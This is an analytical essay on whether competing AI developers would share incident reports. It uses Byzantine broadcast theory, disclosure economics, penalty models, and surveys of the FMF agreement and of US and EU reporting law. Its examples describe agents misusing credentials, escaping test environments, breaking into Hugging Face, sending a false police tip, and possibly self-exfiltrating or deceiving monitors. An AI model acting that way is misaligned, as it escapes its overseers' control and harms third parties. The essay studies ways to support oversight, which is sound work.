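When S is silent, A can't tell whether S is faulty or just slow. If A delivers SF after a week, S may turn out to be correct, and the rules allow SF only when S is faulty. If A refuses to deliver SF and S has crashed, A waits forever. No waiting time avoids both errors. Developers could probably solve this problem for forwarding reports by agreeing to check an inbox every day and pass on whatever arrives within 24 hours.

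The harder requirement is a known slot, a time when everyone expects a message from a particular sender. In the repeated version of the problem that Clement and colleagues study, the parties take turns as the sender, so everyone knows whose message is due in each instance. A replicated database can work this way because it can give every machine a regular turn. Incidents don't follow a schedule, and C can't start counting days from S's incident because C doesn't know it happened.

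A reporting deadline doesn't necessarily create a slot. If S must report within two weeks of discovering an incident, only S knows when the two weeks began. Starting the clock when S announces that it has had an incident wouldn't help, because S could avoid the deadline by not announcing it.

The developers could create a slot by running the protocol on the first day of every month, once for each company. A company with no incidents would then need to send something, such as a report stating that it had none. Otherwise the others would deliver SF ("sender faulty") even though it had done nothing wrong.

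Even a justified SF is much less useful than a report. It shows that S missed its slot but not what S's model did, so engineers at the other five companies still don't know which flaw to look for in their own models.

### Proof, suspicion and faults that nobody can see

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, examine which faults the correct parties can detect if they pool all their evidence. They assume an asynchronous network in which parties sign their messages, and they count only the sending and receiving of messages as evidence. They sort every possible fault into four classes:

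- In a commission fault, a party sends messages that no correct party would send. The messages themselves are enough to show the fault.
- In an omission fault, a party fails to send or receive a message when it should. To establish the fault, observers also need to know that something did not happen.
- In an ambiguous fault, observers know that somebody is faulty but can't tell whether it is one of the parties they suspect.
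- In a non-observable fault, everything the observers have seen is compatible with every party being correct.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that only commission and omission faults can be detected. Equivocation is a commission fault. The conflicting signed texts prove that S equivocated, and nothing S sends later can undo that proof.

An omission is different because, in the paper's words, "there is no self-contained proof of an omission fault". Suppose that S sends a report to A but not to C, and C gets a copy from A. C can see that S should have sent it the report too and may reasonably suspect S, but S's email could still arrive. Detection therefore requires only that at least one correct party eventually suspects a faulty party permanently, and that no correct party remains under suspicion forever. A slow but honest developer could come under suspicion and be cleared any number of times.

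Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also give formulas for how many messages detection takes. With six developers, three of them faulty, detecting commission faults takes up to 5 messages for every message in the original protocol, and detecting omission faults takes up to 13. The number rises to 25 if all the correct developers must also agree on whom to suspect of omissions. Six companies could easily handle this many messages. The larger problem is that observers can suspect an omission but never prove it unless the parties know an upper limit on delays. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that with such a limit, observers can establish an omission in finite time and safely suspect the culprit forever.

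In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's model, a party also has local inputs that nobody else can observe. They don't discuss incident reports, but an incident inside S fits this description. If S withholds the report that the sharing rules require it to broadcast, every message the rivals have seen is still compatible with a run in which the incident never happened and S is correct. A withheld report is therefore a non-observable fault by the paper's definitions, and the rivals have no basis even for the kind of suspicion that C had when it received A's copy.

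The proof that nobody can detect such faults compares two runs. In the first, S has no incidents that month. In the second, S has an incident and hides it. The other developers receive exactly the same messages in both runs, however fast those messages travel, so any detector that flags S in the second run would also wrongly flag it in the first.

The result assumes that messages are the only evidence, and Haeberlen and Kuznetsov warn that it may not hold in systems where other evidence is available. If a customer noticed the agent's behavior or an employee leaked the logs, the rivals would have evidence that no broadcast protocol supplies.

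### Why delivery doesn't let developers act together

Even when S sends its report, eventual delivery is not enough for some things developers might want to do with it. Suppose a report reveals a dangerous flaw in a tool that all six companies use, and each is willing to suspend the tool only if the others do so on the same day. Under Bracha's protocol, A can be sure that no correct developer will ever deliver a different text, but it can't tell whether D has delivered the text yet.

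A could ask D for confirmation. Once the confirmation arrives, A knows that D has the report, but D doesn't know whether its confirmation reached A, so it can't be sure that A is ready to act. If A acknowledges the confirmation, A can't be sure that the acknowledgment reached D. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that no number of such exchanges is enough for the parties to coordinate acting at exactly the same moment. That requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Messages cannot create common knowledge if there is no limit on how long they may take.

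Reliable delivery without a time limit produces what Halpern and Moses call eventual common knowledge, which is weaker than common knowledge. It is enough for actions that everyone will take sooner or later, such as checking their own models for the flaw. Companies rarely need to act at exactly the same moment, but asynchronous messages cannot guarantee even a looser target, such as suspending the tool within 48 hours of one another. Halpern and Moses prove that this is true for a window of any length.

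A time limit on delivery helps only if the message is dated. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes a message that is certain to arrive within a fixed period but doesn't include the time it was sent. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another full period, so the two parties never reach common knowledge, even if the period is a nanosecond. If they share a clock and the message includes the time it was sent, they reach common knowledge as soon as the period ends.

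Companies already share a calendar. If S dates its report March 1, and everyone knows that dated reports reach all six developers within seven days, they can all suspend the tool on March 8. Dolev-Strong also allows simultaneous action, because all correct parties deliver at the end of the same round. In both cases the guarantee holds only if messages arrive within the time limit. If the report spends nine days in D's compliance queue, five companies will suspend the tool on March 8 and D will still be using it.

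## When does a developer gain by withholding a report?

Counting every self-interested party as faulty would soon exceed the number of faults a protocol can tolerate. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) therefore adds a category for self-interest. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. An altruistic party follows the protocol even at a loss, and a rational party departs from it only for a net gain. Among n parties, the paper's protocols tolerate up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine ones and allow all the others to be rational. With six developers, one could be Byzantine and the other five self-interested.

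Self-interested parties follow a protocol only if they benefit from doing so. S will therefore report its March incident only if reporting leaves it better off than staying silent and risking discovery.

### What a report costs

Liability is probably the largest cost of sharing a report. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms from AI systems, and hoped that companies and governments would build up and share records of their own. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped, and for companies it blames tort law, under which people sue for harm. Plaintiffs have to establish a harm, and a company may have to hand over incident records that describe harms in detail. A the frank report that would help A's engineers is therefore also the kind that would most help people suing S. In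 March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

Many control incidents harm nobody, which only partly weakens this argument. If S reports in March that an agent took credentials without permission, and a released model does the same to a customer in September, the report shows that S knew of the flaw. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that regulators and prosecutors also want to establish what a company knew and when. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken several unintended actions during testing, including sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The police criticized a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. A developer that had a similar incident and said nothing would have escaped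 the criticism.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This is sensible advice for S and would probably make its models safer, but it wouldn't help A to E, because the knowledge would stay inside S.

Damage to reputation is easier to put a number on, at least for security breaches. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites a finding that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. For a company worth $500 billion, that would be $10.5 billion. An AI incident might cost more or less, and a report shared only among six developers might cost nothing.

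A report might leak, however. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT, a US government-sponsored center that collected reports of security flaws. In 2003, a software company broke off relations with CERT, claiming that the center had passed its reports to potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. AI developers using reliable broadcast would send their reports to competitors deliberately. A rival could learn from the report how S trains or tests its models, and could fix a flaw in its own models without suffering an incident first.

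Developers also have some good reasons for caution. A company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one, so it will file more reports and look worse to anyone who only counts them. McGregor notes that aviation's reporting systems work because people who report a failure know that the system exists to prevent a recurrence. AI has no such culture yet, so the first company to report freely would lack that protection. A detailed report can also give attackers ideas. Still, these are better reasons for delaying a report, trimming it or restricting who sees it than for never sending it.

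IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt, proposes removing the developer's name from damaging reports and giving participants legal safe harbors. Removing the name would provide little anonymity among six companies, because each recipient could narrow the source to the other five, and the technical details may well reveal which one it was.

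### What a report brings in

S might report hoping that its rivals will do the same. Reliable broadcast weakens this motive, because every correct developer gets every report, even if it has never filed one. The others could threaten to cut S off for withholding incidents, but they would need to know that it was doing so.

S also gains if its report prevents an accident at another company, since a bad enough accident could bring restrictions on all six. But the whole industry shares that benefit, while S alone bears the burden of reporting.

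S alone gets the credit for its candor. Gal-Or and Ghose note that a company can show customers it takes security seriously by reporting a breach. This only works if customers hear about the report, which makes leaks and lawsuits more likely. If S reports confidentially to five competitors, it earns little credit with its customers.

### Why silence ought to give a developer away

Economics has a classic argument that S should report anyway. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that under certain conditions everyone discloses, including those with bad news. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, lists the conditions for information that the audience can verify: the sender always has information, the audience knows this, and disclosure costs nothing.

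Suppose six developers have taken the same safety test. Customers know the scores were 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, customers treat every developer as if it scored the average, 5. The developers with 10, 8 and 6 do better by publishing. The silent ones now average 2, so the developer with 4 publishes. That lowers the average to 1, so the developer with 2 publishes. The last developer can stay silent, but everyone now knows it scored 0.

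Economists call this process unraveling. If it applied to incidents, silence would damage S as much as the worst possible report, so S would have no reason to withhold anything milder.

### What changes when there may be nothing to report

Unraveling stops partway if the audience isn't sure that the sender has any information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) study this case for company managers and investors. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the managers have bad news or no news. This gives managers what Duke University's slides call a "benefit of doubt", which lets some informed managers stay silent. S's rivals are in much the same position as these investors.

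A simple version shows how much a developer can hide. Suppose each developer's agents get a score for their behavior over a quarter, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every score equally likely. With probability q, the developer's monitoring reveals the score, and the developer can publish proof of it. Otherwise the developer doesn't know the score and has to stay silent. The audience knows q, but not which developers know their scores. Each developer wants the audience to think as well of it as possible.

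An informed developer publishes if its outcome is better than what the audience would infer from silence. Call that cutoff t. The silent developers then fall into two groups. The uninformed ones make up a share 1 − q of all developers, and their average outcome is 1/2. The ones that are withholding make up a share qt, and their average is t/2. At the cutoff, a developer does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the average outcome of all silent developers must equal t:

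[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt] = t

This simplifies to qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

*Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) starts from the same assumptions, and its more general formula reduces to this one when no rule requires disclosure. Since outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, t is also the share of known outcomes that developers withhold.

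| Chance that a developer knows its outcome (q) | Share of known outcomes withheld (t) | Share of all outcomes withheld | Share of silent developers that are withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 9% | 9% | 90% |

At q = 100%, t is zero and full unraveling returns. But when developers know their outcomes 99% of the time, they still withhold the worst 9% of the outcomes they know, which are the ones their rivals most need to hear about.

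Better monitoring doesn't help much at first. The share of all outcomes that developers withhold hardly changes between q = 50% and q = 90%, peaking at 25% when q = 75%. As monitoring improves, developers publish a larger share of what they know, but they also learn of more bad outcomes they would rather hide.

AI incidents break several of the model's assumptions. Most seriously, a developer can't prove a good outcome. In the test example, unraveling begins when the developer with a 10 publishes its score. A developer with no incidents has nothing comparable to publish, because "our agents never overstepped" might mean only that nobody noticed. The best developers therefore can't set themselves apart from the rest, and unraveling may never start.

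The audience doesn't know q either, because nobody outside S knows how good its monitoring is. S can also change its monitoring. A company that fears lawsuits could keep fewer logs, which lowers its q and makes its silence look more innocent.

Disclosure has costs that the model leaves out. Dye's paper covers information that would move a company's share price if released but wouldn't change its future earnings. An incident report could change S's earnings by helping competitors or prompting a lawsuit. Duke University's slides cite work by Robert Verrecchia (1983) on disclosure costs. With such costs, even a company known to be informed can stay silent, because its news may be too weak to justify the expense. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers release some information selectively, but it too assumes that they can make verifiable announcements.

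The model also assumes a single audience that always prefers higher outcomes. An incident report may reach rivals, customers, regulators and plaintiffs, who would use it in different ways. Uncertainty about what an audience wants is another reason to say nothing, as the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests. If reports go only to rivals, customers can't see who has been silent, so S loses nothing with them by staying silent.

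Finally, an incident report is bad news. In *No news is good news*, a model of disclosure under the threat of lawsuits, investors punish silence when they expect companies to announce good news and reward it when they expect bad news. A developer with an incident to hide can get this reward too, because investors can't distinguish its silence from that of a developer with nothing to report. Nearly all these differences make withholding easier, so the percentages in the table are probably too optimistic.

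### How large does a penalty have to be?

If silence doesn't give S away, a penalty might still make it report. For a company that cares only about its expected gains, the condition is simple. Withholding pays when

benefit of withholding > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose the fine for withholding is $1 million and the chance of detection is 50%. The expected fine is $500,000, so the rule deters S only if it would gain less than that by withholding. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue takes in $500,000 in under five hours. If reporting the incident would delay a product by even a day, S would probably do better to withhold and risk the fine.

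A 50% chance of detection is also a high estimate for an incident that happened entirely inside S. If the chance is 5%, a $1 million fine deters S from withholding a report only when the benefit of withholding is below $50,000. Deterring a benefit of $10 million would take a $200 million fine.

S risks more than the fine. If somebody else reveals the incident, S suffers the bad publicity it hoped to avoid, made worse by the concealment. Plaintiffs can argue that S hid a known danger, and customers may doubt its other safety claims. If these losses came to $40 million on top of the $1 million fine, the expected penalty at a 50% chance of detection would rise to $20.5 million. For a large developer, these losses probably matter much more than a fine of this size, but the expected loss depends just as heavily on the chance of detection.

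Franke and Simons show why the chance of detection can matter more than the size of the penalty. In their model, a company that gets caught has to publish its true value and pay a penalty proportional to what it gained by staying silent. Suppose the penalty equals the gain and the chance of detection is 30%. A company that gets caught loses twice its gain, so its expected loss is 60% of the gain. Doubling the penalty raises the expected loss to 90%, which still leaves the company better off withholding, but doubling the chance of detection instead raises it to 120%, which is more than the company gains.

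A penalty also changes which reports go missing. Without one, companies hide their worst outcomes. Franke and Simons assume that worse violations are easier to detect, so under a penalty the companies with the worst news comply and those just inside the reporting rule stay silent. Even with the strictest detection in the model and a penalty equal to the gain, every informed company whose outcome is in the better half of the range the rule covers still withholds it. Among AI developers, the missing reports would then be the borderline cases, where "significant" leaves the most room for argument. This is an improvement if the worst incidents are in fact easier to detect, but an agent that quietly copied itself to an outside server might be both dangerous and hard to spot.

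In the model, stricter enforcement makes more companies disclose bad news. The companies that stay silent then look better on average, so fewer companies volunteer good news. Fewer companies disclose overall, but investors value companies more accurately on average. For safety reports, the additional bad news would easily make up for the lost good news, because rivals learn much more from an account of a failure than from an announcement of a success.

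Developers could also create a penalty by contract. The IAPS summary suggests a bond that each developer pays before joining a reporting scheme and gets back in stages for taking part in good faith. The bond could be far larger than a typical fine, but S would still compare its benefit from withholding a report with the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it.

### Why might a rival read a report and not relay it?

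Under the forwarding scheme, if S sends its report only to A, the other four developers depend on A to relay it.

A has some reasons to withhold S's report. It could fix its own models and leave its rivals exposed to the flaw. S might also have sent the report in confidence, and would stop confiding in A if the report reached everyone. A's lawyers may not want it to spread unchecked claims about a competitor.

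A also has selfish reasons to relay the report. The report describes S's failure, so publicity mainly hurts S. And A can't keep the advantage for itself if B also has the report and passes it on. The more developers S tells, the less any one of them gains by withholding the report. Suppression by a recipient is therefore probably a smaller danger than suppression by the sender, unless S has told only one trusted rival.

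In the Dolev-Strong protocol, self-interested parties skimp on forwarding only because sending each message has some downside for them. *A Theory of BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, shows that without that downside they have no reason to depart from the protocol, even when some of the others are Byzantine. For A, the downside would be losing a competitive advantage or a confidential source. The paper gives a modified protocol that self-interested parties have reason to follow, but those parties all benefit when the broadcast succeeds, whereas A might prefer that it fail.

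Another approach is to make parties trade. Li, Clement and colleagues, in *BAR Gossip*, designed a system for streaming live video in which a broadcaster sends each piece of the video to a few random viewers, who then swap pieces. A swap has four steps:

1. A formula assigns each viewer a partner, so that viewers can't favor their friends, and others can check the choice.
2. The two partners compare lists of what they hold and work out how many pieces they can trade one for one.
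3. Each sends the other that number of pieces in encrypted form.
4. They exchange the keys that unlock them.

Viewers sign their messages, so a viewer that sends something other than what it promised creates proof of its own misbehavior, and the others can expel it. In tests, more than 99% of the updates got through when every viewer was selfish but none colluded, and more than 93% did when 20% of the viewers were Byzantine.

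One-for-one trading suits video better than safety warnings. If A holds three reports that D lacks and D has nothing to offer, D gets nothing, even though its models may have the flaws they describe. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with viewers who had fallen behind, so they added a second procedure in which a viewer sends useful pieces in the hope of getting something back later. More importantly, their broadcaster is altruistic and wants everyone to see the video. The system only gives recipients a reason to pass on what they have, so it would not motivate S to release its report.

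Aiyer and colleagues address silence more directly. Their protocol lets a party refuse to serve another that hasn't sent an expected message, and impose extra work on one that responds late. When a party can choose between two messages, the protocol also makes both take equal effort, so that the party gains nothing by sending the wrong one. The first two methods work only when a message is expected, and nobody expects a report of an incident they don't know about. The third could be more useful. If developers had to say each month whether they had had an incident, the rules could require as much paperwork for a "no" as for a "yes", so that nobody would say "no" merely to save effort, though this would not outweigh the fear of a lawsuit.

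### Does sharing pay among competitors?

Economists have studied a similar question since the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to pool information about computer security. Their results depend on how the companies compete.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each spend money to prevent breaches. If they share what they learn, part of one company's spending also protects the other. Both companies have lower total costs when an outside body can enforce sharing, but when each is free to choose, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything.

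In the simplest version of the model, suppose that each company would spend $10 million on security by itself, and that when one company shares, the other gets half the benefit of the sharer's spending. If both share, each spends $6.7 million and is as safe as if it had spent $10 million alone. If the first company then stops sharing, the second must spend $10 million again. The first still benefits from half of that, so it can cut its spending to $5 million. The second company now gains nothing by sharing and may as well stop, after which both spend $10 million again.

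Enforced sharing doesn't always make companies safer. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, where a breach causes a loss of 100 units, a company that gets 3 units' worth of shared spending from its partner cuts its own spending from 9 units to 4, and its chance of a breach still falls from 10% to 5%. In another, the company cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, but it still comes out ahead because it has spent less. The model leaves out harm to anybody outside the sharing group, though, and an AI incident could hurt people unconnected to any of the six developers, who would gain little from these savings if incidents became more frequent.

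The model also favors sharing by assuming that neither company profits from the other's breaches. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that such profits alone would give a company some reason to withhold information.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by considering customer demand. In their model, two companies sell competing products, and better security at either can increase demand for both. Sharing by one company then encourages the other to share and invest more. The benefits are greater for larger companies and when closer substitutes make competition fiercer, partly because sharing eases price competition. Companies left to themselves still share less than would be best for society, so Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that a sharing organization seeking the best outcome for society would have to offer stronger incentives.

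Which side of this disagreement applies to AI developers depends on how customers react to an incident at one company. If they lose confidence in AI products generally, S protects its own sales by helping C avoid an incident, as in Gal-Or and Ghose's model. If they switch from C to S, S gains from C's trouble and has a reason to withhold its warning. Both reactions seem likely, perhaps the first after a disaster and the second after a minor embarrassment. S may therefore have more reason to share warnings of catastrophic flaws than of ordinary ones, but reports of catastrophic flaws also carry the greatest legal risk.

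Laube and Böhme review further models, with mixed results. In one, companies share more when their security is more interdependent and share nothing when it is independent. In another, companies share willingly if their information assets complement each other but not if they are substitutes, and competing AI models are closer to substitutes.

In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) model companies that report breaches to an authority, which passes on advice. The authority can impose fines, but its audits can't distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Even on optimistic assumptions about how much the advice helps, they find that it may be hard to set the fines at a level where the law does more good than harm. If S faces the same fine for an unnoticed incident as for a withheld one, it has a reason to watch its agents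 more closely, which works against the temptation to keep fewer logs. But closer monitoring uses money that could go to prevention, and the paper predicts that companies under such a law will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

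## Do today's agreements and laws get reports to other developers?

In late 2026, a developer can report an incident through two main channels, a voluntary agreement among competitors and laws that require some reports to government offices. Whether S's report would reach A to E through either channel depends on whether S must send it, who must receive it and by when, and whether the recipient must pass it on.

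For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the areas where AI security most needs progress. They put information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All the Forum's members signed its agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and restricts it to member companies. It covers three kinds of information:

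- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and tampering with its training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

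S's March incident, in which an agent took credentials and used them outside a test, doesn't fit neatly into any of these three kinds, which concern what a model or an attacker could do rather than what a model did. S could probably share it as evidence of a worrying capability, since the Forum's examples include cyberattacks and autonomy, but S would have to choose to classify it that way.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all connected to safety or security, such as designing evaluations, improving safeguards and fixing a company's own vulnerabilities. A could therefore use S's report to look for the same flaw in its own models, but not to improve a commercial product. If S trusts A to respect that limit, S has one less reason to withhold the report. But the nine uses don't include passing the report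 to a company outside the Forum, so the limits would also discourage A from relaying it to the rest of the industry.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts that could have either harmless or dangerous purposes. Its May brief adds that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

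Neither update gives the number of items shared or names the companies that supplied them. Both would be accurate even if one company had supplied nearly everything and the other five had mostly read it. They also don't indicate whether any member has shared an incident report involving its own agents, and they mention no deadline or duty to share. The February update says the agreement "enables signatories to share information", which permits sharing but doesn't require it.

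A voluntary agreement doesn't require S to report, so S isn't faulty if it withholds a report. If the sharing rules did require one, S would be faulty for withholding it, even though its rivals couldn't detect the fault.

Even a report that S shares may not reach all five rivals. The Forum advises anyone designing a sharing system to identify "which stakeholders need access to what kinds of information", and it wants to avoid sending participants too much low-value material. This advice is sensible for a large collection of jailbreaks, but if S or the Forum's staff can choose who receives an incident report, nothing guarantees agreement among the six.

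The six companies are only part of the industry, since SpaceXAI, the French company Mistral and all the Chinese developers are outside the Forum. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion.

In September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). All three were already Forum members, so closer cooperation among them might produce more reports but wouldn't add recipients.

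Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, is one possible obstacle to sharing. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September, an unnamed source told Claims Journal that the proposal had become part of the annual defense bill, though the article described the chances of Congress passing any AI measure in 2026 as slim. An exemption would remove one objection S's lawyers might raise, but it would not require S to share anything.

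### Deadlines and fines in California and New York

Some US states have gone further and made reporting mandatory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's equivalent, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

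California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If S discovered such an incident on March 1, its report would be due by March 4 in New York and by March 16 in California. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

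New York also defines more carefully when the 72 hours start. They run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. S therefore can't postpone the deadline indefinitely by never reaching a formal conclusion.

Neither deadline starts running until someone notices the incident. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, that Anthropic detected it in late September, and that the company told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a deadline that began at discovery would have done little to shorten it.

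The reports can be brief. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. This information is closer to the header of a split report than to the technical details. A's engineers would learn from it that something had gone wrong at S, but perhaps not what to look for in their own models. A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report, so an honest correction carries no stigma.

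Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. A protocol can treat silence as a fault only if it knows when to expect a message, and this schedule comes close to meeting that requirement. If S's summary doesn't arrive, the office can tell that it is missing even if it hasn't heard of any incident.

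The reporting requirement has some gaps. S can propose a different reasonable schedule, which needs the office's agreement in New York but only written notice in California. The duty covers "any assessment", so S might argue that it had no assessment to summarize that quarter. Most importantly, the summaries cover assessments of risk, not incidents, so S could file every one on time without mentioning what its agent did in March.

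New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California's attorney general also enforces the law there through civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation. For the reasons given earlier about penalties, fines of this size are unlikely to deter a large developer on their own.

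New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up that trained a very big model before earning much money would have to report its incidents but would face no fine under that clause for not reporting them.

### Most control incidents fall below the threshold

S's March incident probably wouldn't trigger either state's duty. Both laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

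1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

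Both states define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

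The March incident hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only under the deception category. But the agent used the credentials it picked up openly and did not deceive anyone. If it had also falsified its logs to hide this from S's monitoring, the incident might qualify, but S would still have to judge whether the behavior showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. An honest developer could reasonably decide that it didn't, and one that wanted to reach that conclusion could easily defend it.

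The same problem arose in a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

The threshold is high because the laws target disasters. A high threshold helps a state office with few staff pay attention to every report it gets. But the events rivals could learn from before a disaster are mostly control incidents and near misses that hurt nobody, and the laws that require reports mostly leave these out. The federal definition of a control incident fits them best, and it would cover S's March incident if the agent's actions counted as significant, but the federal guidance is voluntary.

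Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could conceivably find an incident that S had kept quiet about, though perhaps a year or more after it happened.

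### The European Union's duties

The EU covers more models and can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act of 2024 places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

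The Act leaves "undue delay" undefined. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, supplies deadlines for the first report. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of serious incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
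| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These later reports are useful because a company rarely understands an incident in its first week. They also partly address the Forum's complaint that hurried reports are unreliable, since the first report doesn't have to explain everything.

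S's March incident is more likely to qualify here. If the agent used the credentials to enter another company's systems, S might have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If it used them only on S's own network and did no harm, S probably still wouldn't have to report it.

The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, which is hundreds of times the American maximum for a first violation. By the reasoning of the previous section, a fine that large could deter S from withholding even if the chance of detection were fairly low. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine would be €15 million.

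The EU's rules have already led to at least one notification about a control incident. GovAI reports that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. But GovAI also notes that the EU doesn't require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry, or to submit to an independent investigation. A fast and complete report to EU authorities may therefore do nothing to help the engineers at A.

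Most countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available at the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Federal demands and federal guidance

The US federal government became much more active in October 2026, after several companies' models escaped from test environments that summer. Hoefer describes three steps taken within days of each other. First, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose any incident with their models "immediately" and to repair the damage quickly. The task force then asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should notify federal officials of breaches, hacks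 and similar events. The next day, the three agencies published their ten practices for handling control incidents.

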